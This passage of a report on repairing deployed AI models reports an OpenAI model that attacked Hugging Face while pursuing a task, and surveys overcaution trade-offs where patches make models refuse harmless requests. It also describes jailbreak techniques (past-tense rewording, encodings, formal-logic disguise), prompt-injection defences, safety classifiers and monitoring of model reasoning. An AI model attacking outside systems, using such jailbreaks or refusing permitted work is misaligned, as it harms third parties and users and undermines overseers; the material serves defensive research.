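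Elon Musk's company xAI had several problems in 2025 with the instructions given to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised edit made on 14 May for Grok's statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish the instructions, prevent edits without review and have staff watch for incidents around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

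Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had just told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." xAI blamed different instructions, which it had stopped using but accidentally restored in an update on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that these were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

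xAI's engineers experimented with Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. One was a seemingly harmless instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI found that it led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread. The company removed the old instructions and published the new ones. An operator that reran a stored set of hostile threads after every edit would have had a good chance of catching this problem before release.

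xAI's new model, Grok 4, had a different problem that July. When users asked about contentious subjects, it often searched for Musk's posts before answering, although its instructions did not tell it to. xAI added an instruction against this and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) shows that within days the company had revised the wording again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Using instructions this way is sensible as a stopgap for a fault that training produced.

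### Restricting accounts and tools

An operator can suspend an account, limit how many requests it may send, or reserve a capability for customers whose identity it has checked. If the controls already exist, this takes minutes. These measures can stop a known abuser, but a determined one may open new accounts or split a harmful task among several. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company withdrawing its model because attackers are getting past its filters. The company considers keeping trusted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

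Restricting the model's tools, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does, is the better defence against prompt injection, though it makes the product less useful. Neither kind of restriction reduces bias much unless the operator forbids an entire use, such as screening job applicants.

Checking users' identities lets an operator keep a risky capability available to people with a good reason to use it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens to develop vaccines. OpenAI took a similar approach with its model Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would go to a small group of organisations at first. OpenAI planned to monitor their use before widening access.

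Astra's release was a few weeks late because another OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI did not find out for a week. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes how the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its safeguards. OpenAI required models to run in isolated environments with less network access and restricted the tools available to its more capable models. A new monitoring system passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

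That is much shorter than a week, but it would still be too slow for an attack that takes ten minutes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when it had met the new requirements. These measures mostly protected training and testing inside the company, but an operator can use the same controls on a released agent.

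### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

An operator can pass a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A filter checks each request, and if it detects signs that the user is trying to write attack software, for example, it sends the request to a model with little hacking skill. If the weaker model is already running and has spare capacity, engineers mainly need to set up the routing.

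The main advantage of sending flagged requests to a weaker model, rather than refusing them, is that false alarms do less harm to users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless requests a day, refusing them leaves 10,000 requests unanswered. A weaker model would still give most of those users something useful. The operator can therefore flag more requests and catch more attacks.

Switching to a weaker model works for dangers that depend on the model's abilities. It is a poor fix for bias, because the weaker model may be as biased or more so. The weaker model may also be easier to jailbreak, though this matters less if it contains little information that would help an attacker. Users may not understand why quality drops halfway through a long task, so the operator should tell them when the model has changed.

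### Adding or retraining a safety classifier

A safety classifier reads requests, answers or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. Operators can add one without touching the main model. The Frontier Model Forum compares three kinds:

| Kind of classifier | Setting it up | Cost and delay in use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general language model with instructions to spot harmful text | Easy | Usually highest | Misses harmful tasks that users split into harmless-looking steps |
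| A model trained for the purpose | Takes more work | Usually lower | Slower to develop |
| A probe, which reads the main model's internal calculations | Fairly easy | Lowest | Needs retraining for each new version of the main model |

A probe also requires access to those internal calculations, so a company that rents a model usually cannot build one.

Classifiers can block many jailbreaks and some openly abusive answers. They are much less useful against bias that appears only when answers are compared. If a chat model recommends Brian for an interview more often than Ashley, each answer may look reasonable on its own, leaving a classifier that checks one conversation at a time with nothing to block.

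The computing that classifiers need and the share of requests they refuse have both fallen quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cut refusals to 0.05%. On a million requests a day, that would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800. The system scans in stages, starting with a probe that needs little computing. It also reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. It uses less than a fortieth of the computing needed by a single large classifier that checks every exchange.

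### The rapid-response experiment

Retraining a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model it protects. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed using this to block new jailbreaks soon after they appear, since attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Their best method had four steps:

1. Collect one or a few successful examples of each kind of jailbreak.
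2. Have a language model work out the strategy behind an example and write variants of it for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each kind.
3. Train the filter on the variants together with harmless requests.
4. Adjust the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

They tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o, all behind the same filter. After the filter had adapted to one example of each kind, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kind. For altered versions it had not seen, such as requests in a different code, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

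At those rates, a jailbreak that used to work half the time would work about once in 480 attempts, and an altered version about once in 30. An attacker who made 30 independent attempts with altered versions would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so the operator should also watch for accounts that keep trying.

Most of the benefit came from training on variants of the examples. When the researchers trained the filter only on the original examples, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants. They also had a language model write rules to block attacks by matching particular patterns of text. As one might expect, these rules worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones.

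The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the researchers tested this on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied its harmless training examples, and acknowledge that the filter may have adapted to that collection. An operator with different users could see more false positives.

Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them. That is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but recognising an answer afterwards is too late if that one answer is enough to cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the filter adapts could design attacks around it.

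*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how often a filter needs retraining, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own judgements, without new human labels, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

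This worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed gradually. If a completely new kind appears, the filter may label it harmless and then train on its own mistake. Piet and colleagues built a separate detector that takes the suspected jailbreak out of a prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This detector missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the filter did, but it caught some new kinds that the filter missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts. They assumed that attackers were not trying to beat this particular filter, which is optimistic for a well-known product.

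*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. Without updates, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% of the same requests in a simple encoding. The new filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard, though the hardest attack took 38.

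After all the updates, it scored 85% on familiar prompts, using a measure that combines missed attacks with false positives. It beat the alternatives but would still make many mistakes in a busy service. Learning from unfamiliar prompts is also risky, because some come from harmless users who write in unusual ways.

Developers now retrain filters in response to particular reports, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

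### Separate cut-offs for decision models

The operator of a hiring or lending model can change who gets accepted by moving the score cut-off. An engineer can do this in minutes, but choosing the right cut-off takes data on outcomes in each group, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans, which a lender may need months or years to collect.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the scores are calibrated, so 60% of people who score 0.6 would repay.

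| Score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 450 | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| Applicants in group B | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

In group A, 600 people would repay, and in group B, 400 would. The lender accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more. It wants to equalise the true positive rate, the share of good payers it accepts, so it lowers the cut-off for group B to 0.4:

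| | Group A, cut-off 0.6 | Group B, cut-off 0.6 | Group B, cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 480 | 200 | 320 |
| Accepted, would default | 170 | 100 | 280 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 710 | 700 | 640 |

The change closes a gap of 30 percentage points. It also lowers overall accuracy from 70.5% to 67.5%, because 180 of the 300 extra people the lender accepts would default and 120 would repay. The lender would lose money on these loans unless it earned at least 1.5 times as much from each repaid loan as it lost on each default, and lenders usually earn far less than that.

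The legal objection is that the lender now treats people with the same score differently because of their group. With a score of 0.4, an applicant in group B gets a loan and an applicant in group A is rejected. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US lending rules also generally forbid lenders from considering race or sex when they assess applicants.

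Defenders of separate cut-offs reply that a common cut-off already treats good payers unequally, since it turned away half of them in group B and only a fifth in group A. This argument is weaker when scores are calibrated, because applicants with the same score are then equally likely to repay, whichever group they are in. If the model underrates one group, the argument is much stronger. For example, if people in group B who score 0.4 repay as often as people in group A who score 0.6, separate cut-offs let the lender treat applicants of equal risk equally. The law may still forbid separate cut-offs, in which case the operator would have to correct the scores by retraining the model.

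A lender can also reduce the gap without using group membership by lowering the cut-off to 0.4 for everyone. It would then accept 97% of good payers in group A and 80% in group B, a gap of 17 points, but accuracy would fall to 65%.

The objection is weaker in hospitals, where a high score often leads to extra care and doctors already take sex into account in many decisions. In the readmission model that Davis and colleagues tested, a lower cut-off for women would catch more of their readmissions. It would also cause more false alarms, and men could lose out if the hospital had too few staff to follow up everyone the model flagged.

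## Fixes that change the weights

A chat model that screens job applicants can favour one group without writing anything a filter would catch. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a simple test, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, three commercial models chose Black applicants for interview 6–9 percentage points more often than White ones.

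The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. In one set-up, changing the applicant's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

The remaining option is to change how the model itself responds. Some of the methods below leave the original weights unchanged and instead attach a small module or adjust the model's calculations as it runs. All the methods need more access than an operator usually gets when renting a model.

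### Training on corrected answers and found attacks

In fine-tuning, the developer collects requests x that the model handled badly, pairs each with a better answer y, and adjusts the weights θ to make the better answers more likely. It does this by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

For a jailbreak, y is a refusal. For bias in hiring, the developer could use pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and give both CVs in each pair the same answer.

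Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) report in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that making the small model Llama-2-7B less toxic took 24,576 pairs of answers and about 96 hours of graphics-processor time, or a day on four processors. They also fine-tuned a copy against gender bias, and the share of its sentences containing a gendered word, such as "he" or "her", fell from 29% to 0.

Fine-tuning can change much more than the developer intended. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, studied a jailbreak that only changes the tense of a request. A model that refuses to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail may answer when someone asks how people made them in the past. This worked on Llama-3.1-8B for 42% of the harmful requests they tried. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of refusals and ordinary chat:

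| Share of refusals in the training data | Jailbreak success | Refusals of difficult harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42% | 28.9% |
| 5% | 21% | 50.8% |
| 30% | 3% | 80.3% |

The harmless requests come from a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But the model had clearly become more cautious about a wide range of requests, most of them unrelated to the past tense. On another model, Gemma-2-9B, the 5% mixture stopped the jailbreak entirely but also cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 72.2% to 43.1%. Musser and colleagues had warned of this kind of damage.

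Adversarial training repeats the process with attacks that the developer goes looking for. Ideally, the developer would find the weights that do best against the worst possible attack a:

minimise over θ the average over x of [ maximum over a of L(θ; x, a) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because an attack can be any text. Developers use the strongest attacks they have found, so the protection depends on how well they searched.

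Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection during development. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it built conversations in which the model uses tools, inserted attacks from its automated red-teaming, and trained the model on answers that ignored the hidden instructions. It kept those answers close to the model's normal output to reduce the risk of making it worse at ordinary tasks, and also used reinforcement learning. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proposes searching for attacks and training against them in a continuous loop, much as OpenAI does for Atlas. A similar loop could search for names or other details that change a hiring decision, though the developer would have to pay for a new search and more training each time.

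### A learned prefix as a patch

Arif and colleagues wanted a patch that developers could send to customers between major releases. Theirs is a prefix, a short string of artificial "tokens" that the system puts before every request. A language model turns each token, usually a word or part of one, into a list of numbers. Training can set the prefix's numbers to any values that work, whereas an ordinary instruction can only use lists that correspond to real tokens.

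In Llama-2-7B each list has 4,096 numbers. The patch has 50 tokens, so it adds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's size. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose a safer model as the teacher. The developer needs only its answers, so the teacher can belong to another company.
2. Start the prefix from a written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses."
3. Adjust the prefix so that the patched model imitates the teacher's answers. The formula is the same as for fine-tuning, except that only the prefix changes.
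4. Collect pairs of answers to the same request, a safe one from the teacher (w) and an unsafe one from the original model (l), and train the prefix to prefer the safe one.

The last step uses Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Let p be the probability that the original model gives to an answer and p⁺ the probability that the patched model gives to it. The training minimises the average of −log σ(βr), where

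r = log [p⁺(w) / p(w)] − log [p⁺(l) / p(l)]

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the patch makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Both kinds of training were necessary, since imitation alone barely reduced toxicity, while preference training alone reduced it but damaged the text's fluency.

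The researchers tested separate patches for toxicity, gender bias and harmful answers. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Model | Original | With a written instruction | Patched | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic answer in 25 tries | Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Prompts with a toxic answer in 25 tries | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
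| Sentences with a gendered word | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap between male and female words | Vicuna-13B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B | 70% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

The patch did much better than the written instruction on toxicity and harmful answers. The results on gender bias are less convincing. The gap in the fourth row compares the probabilities the model gives to male and female words as the next word. It is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when all the probability goes to one gender. Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, but its underlying preference hardly changed. The patch did reduce the gap on the smaller Vicuna-7B, from 0.64 to 0.26.

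Avoiding gendered words is also a crude idea of fairness, and it can make answers less relevant to the prompt. When asked to continue "My friend likes gray color, and", the patched Vicuna-7B described someone social and outgoing who enjoys travelling, while the original model's answer at least included something about gray. The patched model gave nearly the same description of a friend who likes collecting.

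The toxicity patch hardly affected general knowledge in the two Llama models, which lost at most 0.6 points on MMLU, but the multilingual model Aya-23 lost 5.4 points.

Training the patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time. The patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model. The training figures don't include the work of making a safe teacher model. But one teacher can serve many models, and Llama-2 became less toxic with Aya-23 as its teacher than with a detoxified version of Llama-2.

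Arif and colleagues also compared the prefix with LoRA, a widely used add-on that makes small changes inside the model's layers. LoRA reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but used about 200 times as many trainable numbers. It also slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%. A developer can avoid most of LoRA's delay by merging it into the model's weights.

The most striking result comes from a jailbreak test on 100 sampled harmful behaviours. Three kinds of attack on three models all succeeded 100% of the time before the patch and 0% afterwards. The models were artificially weak to begin with, because the researchers had fine-tuned them to comply with instructions, without safety training. The test therefore shows that a small prefix can restore refusals to a very compliant model.

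The test cannot show that the patched models are secure. Even if the 100 behaviours were a random sample of what attackers want, an attack with a true success rate of 3% would have no successes in about one such test in twenty. One of the attacks rewrites its prompt after each failure, but it had only five tries per behaviour. Nobody designed an attack to defeat the prefix itself. Adaptive attacks of that kind, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, had beaten most of the published defences they were tried against.

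More importantly, Arif and colleagues report no test of whether these patched models still answer harmless requests. A model that refused everything would also score 0%. For all three models, the patched version and its teacher have the same fluency score to four decimal places in the harmful-answers test. This would be surprising unless both were giving much the same stock refusal.

### Editing chosen weights

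Model editing aims to change only the weights most responsible for a fault. *BiasEdit* (2025) applies this to stereotypes by training a small "editor" network to calculate changes to a few of the model's weights. The edited model should give equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for instance, "He doesn't speak English" should be no more likely than "He went to college and is a teacher." The training also aims to keep the model's predictions for neutral sentences the same.

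Editing a model avoids full retraining, but someone still has to train the editor and choose which layer to change. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested editing on ten small models, each with four kinds of bias. The preference for stereotypes fell in 72.5% of the 40 runs, more often than with any of the three other techniques they tested. The size of the change varied widely between models, and they trained the editor on examples from the same benchmark they used to measure the result, which may overstate the improvement. They did not test editing against jailbreaks.

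### Scaling and shifting activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. They differ from one request to the next, while the weights stay fixed. Park and colleagues' method, ASGuard, adjusts activations to find a repair and then builds it into the weights:

1. Compare cases where the past-tense trick worked with cases where it failed, and find the attention heads that matter only in the successful ones. An attention head is a component that carries information from one part of the text to another.
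2. Multiply each output channel of those heads by an adjustable number: H′ = H ⊙ s, where H is the head's output, s is a list of multipliers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Train only s, so that the model refuses the jailbreak.
3. Keep the multipliers in place and fine-tune the model's weights on refusals. With the vulnerable heads partly suppressed, the model has to learn to refuse by another route.
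4. Remove the multipliers and keep the new weights.

| Model | Jailbreak success | Refusals of difficult harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2% → 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2% → 72.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5% → 60.6% |

ASGuard preserved general knowledge well. Step 3 was important for this, since the multipliers alone had cut Gemma's MMLU score to 50.3%. The paper's claim that the method minimises excessive refusals is true only by comparison with harsher repairs. ASGuard made Qwen refuse more than five times as many difficult harmless requests as before, while fine-tuning with 30% refusals made it refuse 98.5% of them. Another method in the comparison, representation bending, did not increase these refusals on Qwen, but the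 jailbreak still worked 30% of the time. Representation bending might be the better choice for a chatbot that helps schoolchildren with history.

The researchers located the heads and ran the main test with harmful requests from the same collection, so the repair may work less well on other requests. But it did help against other types of attack. On Llama, a repair trained only on the past-tense trick cut the success rate of an attack that disguises requests as formal logic from 30% to 15%.

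ASGuard takes more work than the prefix. Engineers must analyse each model's internals and then fine-tune its weights, which produces a new model, while the prefix is a small file. ASGuard's evaluation is more informative because it measured refusals of harmless requests as well as attacks, but it includes no results on bias.

Karvonen and Marks did use activations to reduce bias. They compared a model's average activations for texts about men and women, and likewise for Black and White people, to find a direction u along which each pair of groups differs. As the model read a CV, they moved its activations v to the midpoint b on that direction:

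v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the average for men were 3 and for women 1, every applicant would get 2. The method requires no training of the model, but it does require access to the activations in every layer. It brought the gap in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, which hiding names would not remove. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points on one model and by as much as 3.7 on another. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and it did not test whether the edited models were easier to jailbreak.

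### When one repair undoes another

That check would have been worthwhile, because adjusting activations for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this even when the only aim was to make a model format its output correctly. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured the effect for a range of behaviours. The adjustments usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points when testers made harmful requests directly, but some raised it by more than 30 points when testers added a simple jailbreak.

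Fixing one kind of bias can also cause another. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false statements in three models. The models' political answers also shifted, by up to 25 percentage points to the right in some cases and 28 to the left in others, which testing only for accuracy would have missed.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, each aimed at bias about race, gender, religion or profession, and scored all four kinds afterwards. Their score combines coherence, C, with the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, S:

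score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Suppose a repair moves S from 60 to 52, close to the ideal of 50, but coherence falls from 90 to 70. The score drops from 72 to about 67, so the model is less biased but worse overall. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. For other kinds of bias, the score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 comparisons, or about 151. If the repairs had no side effects, chance would produce only about 12 such cases at the usual 5% significance level. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so the rates could be lower for today's large models.

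A bias that training removes from one wording can also survive in another. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that safety training made a model reject openly racist statements, while its tendency to link "black" with negative words in an association test rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50%. This probably happened because the trained model read "black" and "white" as colours and so did not apply its caution about race. With names that made race explicit, the figure was 38.5%.

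The GDELT Project's *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* describes the same problem in commercial models. Companies often fixed a bias soon after GDELT reported it, sometimes within hours, but changing a few words in the prompt brought it back. Other fixes disappeared in later updates. GDELT gives no counts. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company changed a filter or the weights.

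Fixing one jailbreak can weaken a model's defence against ordinary harmful requests. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama against the formal-logic attack, the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 0%, but the share of plainly toxic requests that the model refused also fell, from 88.5% to 59.3%. An operator who tested only the attack would have missed the drop in refusals.

Predicting such effects before making a change would help. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how adjusting each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the adjustments' directions explained at most 23% of the pattern of side effects. The paper's forecasting method was better at ranking the side effects and predicting whether each behaviour would increase or decrease. A team could use it to decide what to test first.

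### Combining many patches

Arif and colleagues call their prefixes composable, but their own experiments show how hard it is to combine them. They tried to repair both toxicity and gender bias in Llama-2-7B:

| Repair | Prompts with a toxic answer | Sentences with a gendered word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
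| Second patch trained on top of the first | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on each flaw in turn | 58% | 3% |

Averaging the numbers in two patches destroyed most of what each had learned. The last two methods did better. In both, half the examples in the second round of training came from the first flaw. This technique, called replay, is meant to reduce forgetting, but it did little for toxicity here. When the researchers trained one patch on each flaw in turn without replay, 58% of the prompts still drew a toxic answer, though 9% of sentences had a gendered word, compared with 3% with replay.

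Adding a third patch, for harmful requests, made the forgetting worse. With one prefix trained on all three flaws in turn, the model responded safely to 94% of harmful requests but again gave toxic answers to 85% of the toxicity prompts. With three stacked prefixes, those figures were 100% and 93%. When the researchers averaged the three prefixes, the model responded safely to only 8% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than with no patch.

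Customers also weaken a model's safety when they train it further for their own purposes. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss as another case of forgetting, and finds that existing methods against forgetting reduce it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) offers a repair for customers who did not use those methods. Han and Takahashi found that eight public variants of a small Llama model, some of them deliberately made unsafe, scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the official chat version.

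Han and Takahashi's remedy is a small removable module. It strengthens the direction in the official version's activations associated with refusing harmful requests, and the same module works on all the variants without training. It raised safety by 8.5 points on average, with little effect on responses to harmless requests or general knowledge. On variants of a Qwen model, the safety gains came with larger losses in one or the other. They do not claim that the module withstands attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that publishing it is risky because anyone can subtract the same direction to weaken a model's refusals.

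## Checking a fix and delivering it to every user

After repairing a model, a developer has to check whether the repair works and then deliver it to users. Both are harder than with ordinary software. A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so no number of good answers proves a flaw is gone. Many users also run a version or copy that the developer cannot change.

### Three tests for a fix

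A fix should pass three tests before release:

1. The reported case no longer works.
2. Variants that the engineers have not seen no longer work either.
3. Everything that worked before still works, including answers to harmless requests.

The first test is necessary, though engineers may be tempted to skip it because they built the fix for that very case. For ordinary software, *X.js* (2026) collected known vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, and reran the attacks on the versions that public advisories listed as repaired. In 94 of 947 cases, the attack still worked. Some advisories may have named the wrong version, but two packages were still vulnerable in their latest releases, which had more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week.

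Rerunning an attack once is not enough to check a fix to a language model. If a jailbreak worked in 20% of tries before the fix, ten tries in a row would fail about 11% of the time even if the fix did nothing. It takes 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should also run the attack on the unrepaired version under the same conditions. If it fails there too, something other than the fix has changed, and the result is not evidence that the fix works.

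For the second test, the variants should differ in ways that real attacks or applications might. If an email assistant follows hidden instructions, testers can translate the instructions or move them to an attachment or a calendar invitation. If a hiring model favours some names, they can keep the names neutral and change the college, or add realistic company details like those that brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. People who did not build the fix should write the variants, because the engineers who did will tend to test what they have already thought of.

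The third test looks for side effects, such as a repair that reopens an older flaw or makes the model refuse ordinary requests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a "frozen" regression suite, a compact set of stored tests that covers the product's main tasks and its past failures, including privacy and fairness failures. The operator runs it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. McGregor and Hostetler see every incident as a chance to add a test. These two ideas conflict slightly, because scores from a growing suite cannot be compared over time. An operator can add new tests in dated batches and report each batch separately.

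### How much a clean result proves

A repaired system that shows no failures in n independent tries could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives that limit. After 300 tries without a failure, the true rate may still be about 1%.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

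| Tries without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Most public test sets are too small for the lower rows. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59% of the time. These sets are far too small to test for much rarer failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe answers that appear about once in a million tries. Testers would need three million tries without an unsafe answer to rule out a higher rate.

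The arithmetic also overstates how much testers learn from repeating the same attacks. Suppose they make 300 tries by writing 30 variants of an attack and trying each one ten times. If 3% of possible variants work every time, the chance that none of the 30 works is 0.97³⁰, or 40%. With 300 different variants, the chance that none works would be about one in 10,000. It is therefore usually better to test more variants than to repeat each one more often, provided that each variant gets enough tries to reveal an attack that works only sometimes.

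Developers often publish zero results without the information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. These figures do not convert into a common failure rate, and a "0%" reported without the number of attempts could be a small rate rounded down.

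Bias repairs are also hard to confirm with a small sample. If a repaired hiring model selects exactly half of the applicants from each of two groups of 400, the measured gap is zero, but the true gap could still be about 7 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 applicants from each group. Few employers see that many in a year, so there is good reason to check the repair with matched CVs instead.

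### Why regression tests are harder than for software

An engineer who runs the same test twice on ordinary software usually gets the same result, so a failed test means that something has broken. A language model normally picks each token at random, choosing token i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for the token, and T, the temperature, sets how much chance affects which token the model picks. Near T = 0, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Testers can use that setting to make results more repeatable, but customers who run the model at a higher temperature will get answers that the test never produced.

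Some variation remains even then, because servers process many users' requests together and send them to different processors, which slightly alters the scores (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025).

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model and recorded whether the model refused. A single run matched the majority result for only 92.5% of the prompts, and using three runs raised this to 95%.

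If an operator has 1,000 stored tests and a healthy model passes each one 99% of the time, every release will fail about ten tests by chance. A rule that blocks any release with a failed test would block practically every release, and engineers would soon start overriding it.

A better rule compares failure rates before and after the change. The operator needs about 280 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%. Doing that for every test would take 280,000 runs per version. But the operator can sort the tests into 40 groups of 25 and run each test 12 times, which gives 300 runs per group and 12,000 in all. If one test in a group starts failing every time, the group's failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%, and an engineer can find that test by checking the 25 individually.

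In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies building on somebody else's model sort their tests into groups. Each group covers one kind of damage and has its own threshold, so that better results elsewhere cannot hide a new weakness. In their example, an assistant that writes code must pass more than 95% of the tests on database work, format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations. They set the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, and regard finding a sounder method as an open problem. A model is less likely to meet the threshold of zero violations the more tests an operator runs, so an operator could improve its chances of passing by testing less.

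### Releasing to a few users first

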